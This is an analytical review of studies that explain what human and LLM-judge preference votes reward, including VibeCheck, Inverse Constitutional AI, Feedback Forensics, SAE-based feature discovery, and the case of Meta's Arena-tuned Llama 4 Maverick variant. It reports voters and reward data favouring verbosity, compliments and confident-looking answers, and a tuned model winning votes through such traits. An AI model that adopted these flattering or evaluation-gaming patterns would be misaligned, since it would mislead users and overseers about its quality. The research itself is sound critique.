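The coefficients also depended on the kind of prompt. Dunlap and colleagues fitted the predefined features separately to STEM and writing prompts, a simple way to let a prompt predicate change the weight of a response feature. Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on STEM prompts. Logical rigour had the most influence on STEM votes and little on writing votes. The paper's text also lists formality among the traits that helped on writing prompts, but the caption of the accompanying chart lists detailed explanations instead.

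VibeCheck calls this preliminary evidence that preferences depend on the task, because it didn't compare the same voters on both kinds of prompt. The samples were also small. If the regression is fit to around 300 pairs and the answers differ on a feature in 60% of them, the margin of error on that feature's coefficient is about 0.3, or more if features overlap. The charts run from −0.8 to 0.8, so the smaller contrasts are unreliable. The reversal for humour is believable mainly because most people would have expected it.

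For STEM prompts, VibeCheck found only seven features that passed the separability cut-off. Three were nearly the same: "engagement and enthusiasm", "interactivity and engagement", and "tone and enthusiasm". A more useful one was whether code handled errors and checked the user's input.

Dunlap and colleagues suspect that votes on STEM prompts were harder to predict because they depended more on whether answers were correct. VibeCheck is poorly equipped to test this, because GPT-4o may not propose correctness as a feature, and even if it does, the judge models have to identify the right answer. In one of the failures they published, a user asked which way the parabola *x* = *ay*² opens if *a* is negative. GPT correctly answered that it opens to the left and Llama answered that it opens down, but GPT-4o-mini judged Llama's answer to be more technically accurate.

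Another published failure involves a question about whether a medical journal is fully open access. The correct answer depends on when the user asked, and the training data of the two models and the judges ended on different dates. Dunlap and colleagues note that such questions make the scores unreliable and lower the agreement between judges. Better judges would help, but scoring ten features on 839 pairs, with two judges and two orders, takes 33,560 calls.

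### Summaries, mathematics and captions

VibeCheck also compared models on three other tasks, where GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, chose the better answer in each pair. Dunlap and colleagues removed the ties. They report that certain traits correlate with "human preference" on the summarization and math tasks, but the preferences there were those of the two LLM judges.

The summarisation task used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Cohere's Command X and TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters, had similar average win rates on HELM, a public benchmark suite, but the judges preferred Command X in 71.12% of pairs. Its summaries had clear introductions and conclusions, gave specific examples, and covered more viewpoints and emotional aspects of a story. TNLG's were choppier and more objective. All of Command X's traits had positive coefficients. In the published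 example, the models were told to write three sentences, and TNLG did so while Command X wrote four. None of the ten features measures whether a summary followed its instructions.

For mathematics, Dunlap and colleagues used MATH benchmark problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405b had solved, so that correctness couldn't explain any preference between them. The judges still favoured GPT-4o in 76% of pairs. Llama divided its solutions into steps under headings, wrote more conversationally, and explained even trivial arithmetic at length. Over-explaining had a negative coefficient, while a formal tone and frequent mathematical notation had positive ones. One of the judges was GPT-4o, though, so part of the 76% may reflect a bias towards its own style.

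The captioning task compared GPT-4V's and Gemini-1.5-Flash's descriptions of 1,000 photographs. GPT-4V wrote its captions as little stories, with poetic language and guesses about what the people felt, while Gemini mostly described what was visible. The judges preferred GPT-4V's caption in 80% of pairs.

On MATH, regressions on five features correctly identified the model that wrote 97.09% of answers and predicted 72.79% of preferences. The figures were 99.13% and 89.02% on captions, and 71.29% and 61.42% on summaries.

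### Could authorship alone predict the preferences?

Suppose the judges prefer GPT-4o's solutions for a reason that no feature describes. The features can still predict the judges' choices, because they help identify which answer GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o usually wins. The test of an explanation is whether the features predict preferences better than always guessing that GPT-4o wins.

Let *w* be the more popular model's share of wins and *m* the share of pairs in which the features identify the author. A predictor that guesses the author and then picks the popular model is right in two cases: when it identifies the author and the popular model won, or when it mistakes the author and the popular model lost. Its expected accuracy is

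$$m\,w + (1-m)(1-w)$$

For MATH this gives 0.9709 × 0.76 + 0.0291 × 0.24, or about 74.5%. The same sum works for all six comparisons.

| Comparison | Popular model's wins | Author identified | Expected from authorship alone | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, all prompts | 50% | 80.34% | 50.0% | 59.34% |
| Arena, STEM | 56% | 68.71% | 52.2% | 57.31% |
| Arena, writing | 57% | 77.19% | 53.8% | 62.04% |
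| Summaries | 71.12% | 71.29% | 59.0% | 61.42% |
| MATH | 76% | 97.09% | 74.5% | 72.79% |
| Captions | 80% | 99.13% | 79.5% | 89.02% |

The calculation assumes that the test pairs have the same win rate as the whole dataset, and that mistakes about authorship are independent of preference. Under the second assumption, GPT-4o should still win 76% of the time when its solution looks like Llama's. If it wins less often in those cases, the features carry information about preferences beyond authorship, and the reported accuracy should exceed the expected accuracy.

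On MATH it is slightly below. With 218 test pairs the margin of error is about six points, so the results don't rule out a small effect of style, but they offer no evidence for one. Always choosing GPT-4o would have been right in 76% of pairs, more often than the regression was. On the summaries, the features did better than the expected figure by about two points, which is well within the margin of error, and always choosing Command X would have done better than the features by almost ten.

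For captions, however, the features predicted nearly ten points more than authorship would, so they must have captured something in the wording that helped predict which of GPT-4V's captions would lose. The coefficients may still largely reflect the judges' instructions, which listed creativity and level of detail among the qualities to consider, because VibeCheck's features for captions included imaginative language and intricate detail. To save money, Dunlap and colleagues also compared the captions without the photographs, so a vivid detail that wasn't in the picture could look like a strength.

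The individual coefficients for captions are even harder to trust. Their chart runs from −15.6 to 15.6, and a coefficient of 15.6 would multiply a caption's odds of winning by about six million. Regressions tend to produce such values when several inputs contain nearly the same information, because one coefficient can then grow very large as long as another cancels it.

### What a comparison of two models can separate

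The MATH result shows how a meaningless feature could get a large coefficient. If GPT-4o ended every solution with a star and Llama never did, a regression with only that feature would give the star a coefficient of ln(0.76 / 0.24), or about 1.15, even if the judges never noticed it. The coefficient would reflect everything else that made the judges prefer GPT-4o.

Real features such as step headings are in nearly the same position. Almost every solution with "Step 1" at the top came from Llama, so very few pairs can show whether the judges disliked the headings or something else about Llama's solutions. When five features all reveal which model wrote a solution, the regression divides the effect of GPT-4o's popularity among them, and a handful of unusual pairs determines how much it assigns to each. Adding the model's identity as another input wouldn't solve the problem on MATH, because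 the features would then have almost nothing left to explain.

The Arena data are much better in this respect. Llama won half of its battles there, so knowing which answer it wrote doesn't help predict the votes overall. The 59.34% must come from differences between battles. For example, Llama joked in some answers and not in others, and the regression could compare how those answers did. The results are also consistent with each other. If Llama's style won it votes and it still won only half of its battles, something else must have lost it about as many votes, and its weakness on hard prompts is an obvious candidate.

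An even overall score doesn't completely remove the problem, because Llama won 57% of the battles on writing prompts and 44% on STEM prompts. The coefficient on a feature that mostly applies to writing, such as humour, can still include the effect of whatever else made Llama popular there. This distortion can't be large, since knowing which model wrote each answer would predict at most 57% of those votes. Other confounders can vary from one battle to another. For example, Llama may have joked on easy prompts, where its answers also happened to be right.

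The study gives decent evidence that Arena voters more often chose answers that were funnier, better formatted and less preachy, at least outside technical subjects. It gives weaker evidence that they chose them for those reasons. Dunlap is more confident in her dissertation, where she writes that when people use VibeCheck to find out why users prefer one model, the answer is usually "something qualitative and specific", such as that the model is funnier or more likely to hedge.

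Dunlap and colleagues end their earlier paper with two plans that would test this. They hope to compare more than two models at once, which would help because several models can share a trait without being equally popular. They also hope to develop interventions that use the discovered features to make a model's answers more popular. If voters liked Llama for its jokes, they should like its answers less when someone removes the jokes and changes nothing else.

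## Principles recovered from votes, and the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

VibeCheck first looks for ways in which two models differ, then checks whether voters cared about them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the votes and prompts a language model to explain why one of two answers won. Constitutional AI trains chat models by having an LLM judge answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to find a list that would lead an LLM to reproduce judgments people have already made.

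### From votes to a list

The goal is to find the constitution *c* that solves

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ is the annotators' original choices, and $p_M(c)$ is the choices model *M* makes when its prompt contains the list *c*. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The list may have at most *n* principles, usually five, so it has to summarise the choices rather than record each one.

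Nobody can try every possible list, so the algorithm takes a shortcut in five steps:

1. **Generate.** An LLM sees one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes rules of up to ten words that might explain the choice. A second prompt tells it that the annotator was looking for bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering rules.
2. **Cluster.** The algorithm groups rules whose embeddings are similar.
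3. **Deduplicate.** It keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** An LLM reads each pair and notes which answer each rule favours, or that the rule doesn't apply. The algorithm compares these verdicts with the annotators' labels.
5. **Filter.** It drops rules that are wrong more often than right, and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct verdicts minus incorrect ones and keeps the top *n*.

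The finished list then goes into a judge model's prompt, with instructions to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random otherwise.

Unlike a regression, this procedure fits no weights. It tests each rule alone, so two rules that mean nearly the same thing both get full credit. If one rule favours the more detailed answer and another favours the more concise one, the list doesn't show which matters more. The judge may resolve the conflict sensibly, for example by preferring detail in a tutorial and brevity in a translation, but a reader of the list can't see how. Findeis and colleagues suggest extending the method with a regression to weigh the rules.

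### How well the lists reproduce the choices

The table gives the average agreement over six runs. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge on the synthetic data and GPT-4o on the rest.

| Choices to reproduce | Judge without a list | Judge with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, ordinary tastes reversed | 0% | 84.4% |
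| AlpacaEval | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Arena user A | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Arena user B | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM group A | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM group B | 57.1% | 61.5% |

Each synthetic dataset had 30 pairs built from three known rules. The arbitrary tastes included cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry, and the ordinary ones were for truthful, helpful and polite answers. The lists of rules clearly contained information that the judge lacked, although the researchers tested them on the same pairs used to produce them. Testing the rules against the labels was essential. When Findeis and colleagues skipped this step and the filtering, and picked rules at random from the clusters, agreement on the arbitrary tastes fell to 51.7%.

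AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers, each labelled by four people, is a more realistic test. Each run used 65 pairs to write the list of principles and another 65 to test it. The list didn't help GPT-4o, which already agreed with the annotators on 73% of pairs without it. So the researchers also reversed the labels, counting the answer the annotators had rejected as the preferred one. The list then raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed labels from 27% to 66%.

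The 66% is less impressive than it looks, because inverting the choices of the judge without a list would have given 72%. One list for the reversed labels included "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic", and a rule like that can lead the judge to pick bad answers in general. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules may bring out an "opposite persona" that also affects pairs the rules don't cover. The 66% would then measure how well the rules reversed the judge's choices in general, rather than how many choices the five rules explain.

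The results for individual users are even weaker evidence. User A cast 12 votes and user B only 9, so the lists' gains amounted to about one vote for A and about half a vote for B. There were no held-out votes to test the lists on. One of A's rules was to avoid "unrelated commentary on exercise perceptions", which describes a single conversation rather than a general preference.

Each of the two PRISM groups consisted of people born in a different region. Kirk and colleagues had found that group A ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and that group B ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. To find out why, Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which members of group A had preferred Mistral's answer, and 80 in which members of group B had rejected Llama's. The principles recovered from group A's votes favored concise answers, while those from group B's often favored more detail. But Mistral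 wrote the winning answer in all of group A's pairs, so a principle favoring any habit of Mistral's would reproduce the choices, whether or not anyone in the group liked that habit. VibeCheck had the same problem on the MATH benchmark, in a less extreme form.

### Can different lists fit equally well?

Different lists of principles can explain the same votes, as Findeis and colleagues acknowledge. They cite the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where quite different models fit the same data about equally well. The lists they publish for AlpacaEval with its original labels show how much the explanations can differ. The list with the highest agreement favours redundant information, detailed context and practical examples, while the one with the lowest favours a neutral tone, correct spelling and a sense of personal experience. Only the first would lead a reader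 to conclude that annotators liked long answers.

Agreement across the six runs ranged from 63% to 72%. With 65 test pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, so even the gap between the lowest and highest results may be due to chance. Each run also drew its own sample of pairs, which explains some of the variety in the lists. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o did at least as well without a list. When the judge's preferences already match the annotators', almost any sensible list will appear to reproduce the annotators' choices.

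How often a single rule agrees with the labels is more informative, because it doesn't depend on the other rules in the list or on the judge's own preferences. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 rules, selected those that looked like undesirable biases, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with the labels in 57.1% of the Arena pairs the rule applied to and 57.7% of the PRISM pairs, even though Kirk and colleagues had told the PRISM models to keep their answers short. Choosing the answer with a numbered list agreed 62% of the time on the Arena and more than 70% of the time on PRISM and AlpacaEval. Choosing the answer that puts neutrality ahead of information agreed 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on the Arena.

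These results don't prove that annotators followed these rules, but a reward model trained on the data could still learn them. Findeis and colleagues also warn that a list with no harmful rules is not evidence that the data contains none.

### Measuring the strength of a trait

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025; figures here are from the 2026 revision) turns these records into a measure that works for both preferences and models. It mostly uses a fixed list of 40 traits, some of them taken from the output of Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck, so that results are comparable across datasets. The researchers also tried discovering principles from scratch on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset with several labels per pair. Most of the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI fitted only particular comparisons, and a judge given a list of discovered principles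 reproduced the choices no better than a judge without one.

For each pair and trait, Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the response that shows more of the trait, or answers "both" or "none". *Relevance* is the share of pairs in which it picks one. *Strength* is then

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

where κ is Cohen's kappa between the judge's picks and either the human votes or the authorship of a given model. Because the judge sees the two responses in random order, the researchers set chance agreement at one half, so κ is twice the rate of agreement minus one. Strength therefore works out as the number of pairs where the trait and the vote point the same way, minus the number where they point in opposite ways, divided by all pairs. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks its principles by the same difference, and with authorship in place of votes, strength is essentially VibeCheck's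 separability score.

In the Arena data, for example, one response had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, and the more structured response won 62% of those. Kappa is 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, and strength is 0.24 × 0.71, or 0.17.

A strength is not a regression coefficient, because the calculation doesn't hold other traits fixed. Strength also tends to be larger for common traits than for rare but decisive ones. Only 7% of Arena pairs differed in whether a response refused to answer, but the refusal lost about seven times out of eight, which gives a strength of −0.05. Length differed in 96% of pairs, and the longer answer won only 58% of them, but the strength for length is 0.16.

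### What goes with winning in three datasets

Findeis and colleagues measured 10,000 English Arena conversations from June to August 2024, about 8,000 conversations from PRISM, and 10,000 pairs from MultiPref.

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
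| More confident | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| More ethical considerations | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.05 |

Longer answers did well in every dataset. Politeness and ethical considerations were associated with winning in the two datasets with recruited annotators but not on the Arena. PRISM's conversations were mostly about values and controversial subjects, where a comment on ethics may be part of a good answer. VibeCheck found that such comments were associated with losing, but its finding came from Llama 3's battles with two particular models. The zero for ethics on the Arena suggests that the pattern doesn't hold for the Arena as a whole.

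Each MultiPref pair has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4-Turbo. All three kinds of annotator favoured the same traits, but to different degrees. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

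The result for factual correctness needs the most caution. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena pairs by hand on ten traits. The judge picked the same response as they did 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness, even though the two researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time. The judge also tended to rate longer, better formatted and more confident answers as more correct, so part of the apparent preference for accuracy may be a preference for answers that look accurate.

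### GPT, Claude and Gemini over time

Findeis and colleagues had ten models answer 500 Arena prompts and measured how each differed from GPT-4o. A strength of zero here means the model shows a trait about as often as GPT-4o does.

OpenAI's chat models changed the most. The gap between a family's highest and lowest strength, averaged over all 40 traits, was 0.26 for GPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. GPT-5-Chat was somewhat wordier than GPT-4o, with a strength of 0.23, while GPT-5.1-Chat was far terser, at −0.85. The strength for bold and italic text fell from 0.69 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.50 for GPT-5.1-Chat, but rose from −0.42 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro often complimented the user's question (0.55), but Gemini 3 Pro did so no more than GPT-4o (−0.03).

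Since a Gemini model had done the judging, the researchers repeated it with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two judges' scores agreed closely on verbosity but less well on several other traits. With both judges, for example, later Claude models scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet for use of bold and italics, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself scored −0.42 with the Gemini judge and −0.18 with the Claude judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated more polite than GPT-4o by the Gemini judge (0.47) and less polite by the Claude judge (−0.22). For casual language, GPT-5.1-Chat scored 0.03 with one judge and 0.63 with the other. Findeis and colleagues advise using a second judge to confirm any difference between model families on a single trait. The same caution applies to the politeness figures for MultiPref and PRISM, which come from the Gemini judge alone.

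### The model on the Arena and the model Meta released

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that score put the experimental version in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it wasn't the version available to the public.

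On 8 April the Arena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it had entered a chat-optimised version and that it experiments with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which adds that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. The Arena then tested the released version, and Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post of 11 April that ranks it 32nd.

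The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described the experimental version's answers in the published battles as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. To measure the difference, Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and had their judge compare its answers with the experimental version's.

They did not test whether Arena voters favoured the traits that differed, but their general Arena data from 2024 allows a rough check. The last column of the table, calculated from their kappas, shows the share of those earlier votes won by the response with more of the trait. This share is a fairer guide here than strength, because strength is low for traits that are rare on the Arena, and the experimental version showed most of these traits in nearly every answer.

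| Trait | Strength, experimental against released version | Share of votes won in the 2024 Arena data |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 | 58% |
| More bold and italics | 0.96 | 57% |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 | 59% |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 | 51% |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 | 49% |
| Compliments the question | 0.92 | 57% |
| Friendlier | 0.92 | 53% |
| Expresses more emotion | 0.87 | 58% |
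| More empathetic | 0.84 | 54% |
| More casual language | 0.83 | 60% |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 | 64% |
| More formal language | −0.37 | 53% |
| More concise | −0.75 | 40% |

A strength of 0.92 for compliments means the experimental version was the more complimentary of the two on at least 92% of the prompts. No model in the comparison with GPT-4o differed that consistently on any trait. But strength doesn't measure how large the difference was in each answer, so the 0.97 for verbosity would be the same whether the experimental version's answers were slightly longer or five times as long.

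Voters had favoured most of the traits, but only mildly. For length, bold text, enthusiasm, compliments, emotion and casual language, the response with more of the trait won 57% to 60% of the time. Active engagement and personal pronouns, two of the most consistent differences between the versions, had almost no effect on the 2024 votes. Following the requested format was the trait voters had favoured most in the table, and the experimental version was worse at it. Only about 2% of the 2024 pairs differed in emojis, too few to tell what voters thought of them.

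The percentages can't be added together, because the same answers tend to be long, enthusiastic and full of bold text. They also describe ordinary differences between models in 2024, so the check can't show how people react when all these traits are so extreme at once. A voter who likes a little enthusiasm, for example, may not want it in every answer.

The published battles include the votes, but we couldn't use those to determine which traits mattered, because the experimental version was so uniform that any of these traits would mostly identify it as the author. Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd is better evidence, because the two versions shared a name and a base and differed in their tuning. The comparison comes closer than anything in the VibeCheck study to removing a model's style and measuring the change in its votes, and it is good evidence that the chat tuning won votes.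 But the tuning changed at least ten traits at once, and perhaps others that nobody measured, so we can't tell whether voters were responding to the length, the compliments or something else.

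## What seven human-feedback datasets reward

Movva and colleagues look for recurring differences between paired responses across a whole dataset, rather than between particular models, then test which differences predict the labels. They analysed seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, PRISM, HH-RLHF, the Reddit comments, Community Alignment, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data behind the Tulu 3 models. Most of their findings concern the first five.

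### Measurable and expressed preferences

The probability of an example in a preference dataset is a product of three factors, for the prompt *p*, the responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the label *y*:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

A *measurable preference* is a feature on which the paired responses differ. It depends only on the first two factors, so researchers can look for it before anyone labels the responses. An *expressed preference* is a feature that predicts the labels, so it also depends on the third factor.

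Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the models write only secular replies, votes on those replies cannot reveal this disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, and they found the problem when they had 21 LLMs answer 60 everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses from one model included a reply that reflected traditional values, although people in all five countries they surveyed varied widely in the values they preferred.

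Zhang and colleagues raised the 15% to 60% by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They used this technique to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons.

### From embeddings to described features

Before looking for features, Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, but kept those where it was doubtful whether such an answer existed. (Their appendix says they removed pairs marked "subjective", which is presumably a slip.) Correctness may decide the label on the removed prompts, and embeddings probably don't encode correctness. They also removed non-English conversations. Their results therefore cover advice, opinion and creative writing in English, and can't show how much voters care about a right answer.

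An embedding model from OpenAI then turned each response into 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtracted one response's list from the other's:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}$$

Whatever the two responses share, such as their general topic, should largely cancel. The difference contains useful information, but its 1,536 entries have no names. To find nameable parts, Movva and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on these differences. An SAE is a small network that rewrites its input using only a few active units and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

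$$z = S(W e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = D z$$

where *W* and *D* are tables of learned weights and *S* sets all but the largest activations to zero. Training makes the rebuilt difference as close as possible to the original.

The SAE has 32 units and limits the number active to an average of four per pair. In a batch of 100 pairs, it keeps the 400 largest activations, so a pair that differs in many ways can use more than four units. Because so few units are active per pair, a unit is most useful if it represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response having headings and the other not.

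Activations in most SAEs can't be negative, so an ordinary SAE learned separate units for headings in response A and headings in response B. Movva and colleagues allowed negative values, which merged the two units, so the sign of an activation shows which response has more of the feature.

The choice of 32 units is a matter of judgement. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 units produced 72 distinct features with reliable descriptions, three times as many as the 32-unit SAE. But larger SAEs predicted preferences no better on average across the seven datasets. The 32-unit SAE's features summarise how responses differ but don't cover every difference.

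Next, GPT-5 puts each unit into words by reading five pairs on which the unit is strongly active and describing what distinguishes the responses. It does this for five different samples of pairs, which gives five candidate descriptions. GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and, given only a description, marks which response fits it better. The correlation between these marks and the unit's activations is the description's *fidelity*. The best candidate stays if its fidelity differs significantly from zero after a correction for testing many units.

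On average, 19.6 of the 32 units passed. Replacing the SAE with principal components, the main directions of variation in the data, lowered the average to 4.9. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* uses much the same procedure to describe the preferences of LLM judges.

Passing this test doesn't require a close match. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average fidelity was 0.33. A description can therefore be right about the general direction of a unit and still miss much of what activates it. This matters because the regression uses the activations:

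$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of unit *j*, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures the effect of the activation, but the reader sees only the phrase used to describe it. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations.

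They also checked whether the features depend on arbitrary choices. On HH-RLHF, a second embedding model and a second random seed both produced similar lists. This is reassuring because an earlier method, VibeCheck, can return different features on each run, but the published evidence is a few matched examples. All five pairs of descriptions from the two seeds concern ways of not answering the user directly. With so many related features on each list, a close match is easier to find than it would be on a more varied dataset.

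### How well the features predict the labels

The next table gives the AUC on held-out pairs for three predictors: the SAE's units, the full embeddings, and a reward model fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B. The last column gives the SAE units' improvement over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | SAE units | Embeddings | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain |
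|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% that Movva and colleagues report is the average of the five shares. Dividing the average gains gives 65%. Their other figure, that the units achieve 84% of the embeddings' gain, is also an average of five shares. The spread between datasets matters more than either figure. A few units predict Arena votes almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what the reward model learned.

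Most of the loss in AUC on HH-RLHF happens before the SAE is applied, because the embeddings alone reach only 0.647. The embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt, and adding terms for how the two interact raised the AUC to 0.674. Some of what annotators rewarded therefore depended on what the user had asked. Information about the prompt may also have helped Sharma and colleagues' 24 questions on the same dataset, since several asked GPT-4 how well a response suited its prompt.

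The prediction test also seems to use all 32 units, including the dozen or so without a reliable description. If so, the AUC of 0.672 is an upper estimate for the described features alone. Still, a few features may provide much of the predictive power. An earlier version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* (2025), found that five to ten features accounted for much of what embeddings could predict in six datasets.

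### Do the features match people's own reasons?

Many annotators for Community Alignment explained in writing why they chose a response. Movva and colleagues did not give the SAE these explanations, so they could use them to check its features. An LLM judge compared each of 5,000 explanations with the four features active for that pair of responses. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. For example, one annotator wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the feature for lists was active.

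The gap of 27 points is good evidence that the features describe things people noticed. It is weaker evidence about what people rewarded, because the judge had instructions to ignore direction. An annotator who liked a discussion of AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". Annotators are also likely to mention whatever made the chosen response stand out, even if they chose it for another reason. Movva and colleagues cite a classic psychology finding that people describe their own reasoning poorly.

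In another check, three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted labels. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful, meaning the researcher would explore them further when studying the dataset. The study fairly calls this a "sniff test", since the raters judged whether a feature was clear and worth pursuing, not whether people had chosen responses because of it.

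Movva and colleagues also compared their SAE-based method with Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues. Each method supplied its ten best features for each of five datasets. In regressions that included only one method's ten features, 43 of the SAE's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When the regressions included both methods' features, the counts were 34 and 21.

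The SAE did not do better on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only four of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with eight of Inverse Constitutional AI's. Counting significant features also ignores the size of their effects. The content of the features is more convincing evidence for the SAE. Inverse Constitutional AI proposed broad principles, such as answering "with creativity and clarity", and missed Arena voters' preferences for Markdown formatting and unsafe responses. A developer could do much more with the SAE's specific features. But many features from both methods stayed significant in the same regression, so the two lists partly complement each other.

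### What the responses allow a dataset to measure

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed participants to start conversations about values, but their features are quite different. In PRISM, the responses differ in whether they engage with the question at all. For example, one gives information about abortion and the other declines, or one contains the phrase "As an AI" and the other doesn't. In Community Alignment, the style is fairly constant and the content varies. For example, one response recommends luxury and another something off the beaten path, or one suggests practical steps and another a change of mindset.

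Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the responses were generated. The PRISM responses came from 21 models answering independently, while one model wrote all four candidates in Community Alignment and was told to make them diverse. A team studying people's values could run this check on its responses before paying anyone to label them.

The two designs also have different confounders. PRISM's features can partly identify which model wrote a response, so the effect estimated for a phrase like "As an AI" may reflect other weaknesses of the models that use it, as happened with VibeCheck on mathematics. Community Alignment avoids this problem because a single model writes all the responses being compared. But a model writing four responses to represent different values may build each around a theme, which can displace the answer the user wanted.

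### What people chose

The table lists some of the larger changes in win rate, in percentage points, with length held fixed. A change of −31 means roughly that the response with the feature wins 34.5% of the time and the other response wins 65.5%.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown formatting: headings, lists, bold type | +19 | 45% |
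| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
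| HH-RLHF | Helps with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Long, detailed explanation or anecdote | +29 | 20% |

Direct answers did well across the datasets. Movva and colleagues name structured formatting as the other consistent preference, although PRISM's full list includes a small positive effect (+5) for responses without lists or steps. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. PRISM's annotators, who often discussed religion or abortion, favoured neutral language (+9) and disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (−8), but they disliked refusals to take any position even more. They seem to have wanted the model to engage with a subject without taking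 sides.

The Reddit results show why the descriptions need checking against examples. Concise advice gains 31 points and long explanations gain 29, but a third feature, "detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations", loses 10. Length alone can't explain the 29 points, because the regression holds word count fixed. Readers may have liked short advice on some forums and personal stories on others, or one of the descriptions may not accurately describe what its unit responds to.

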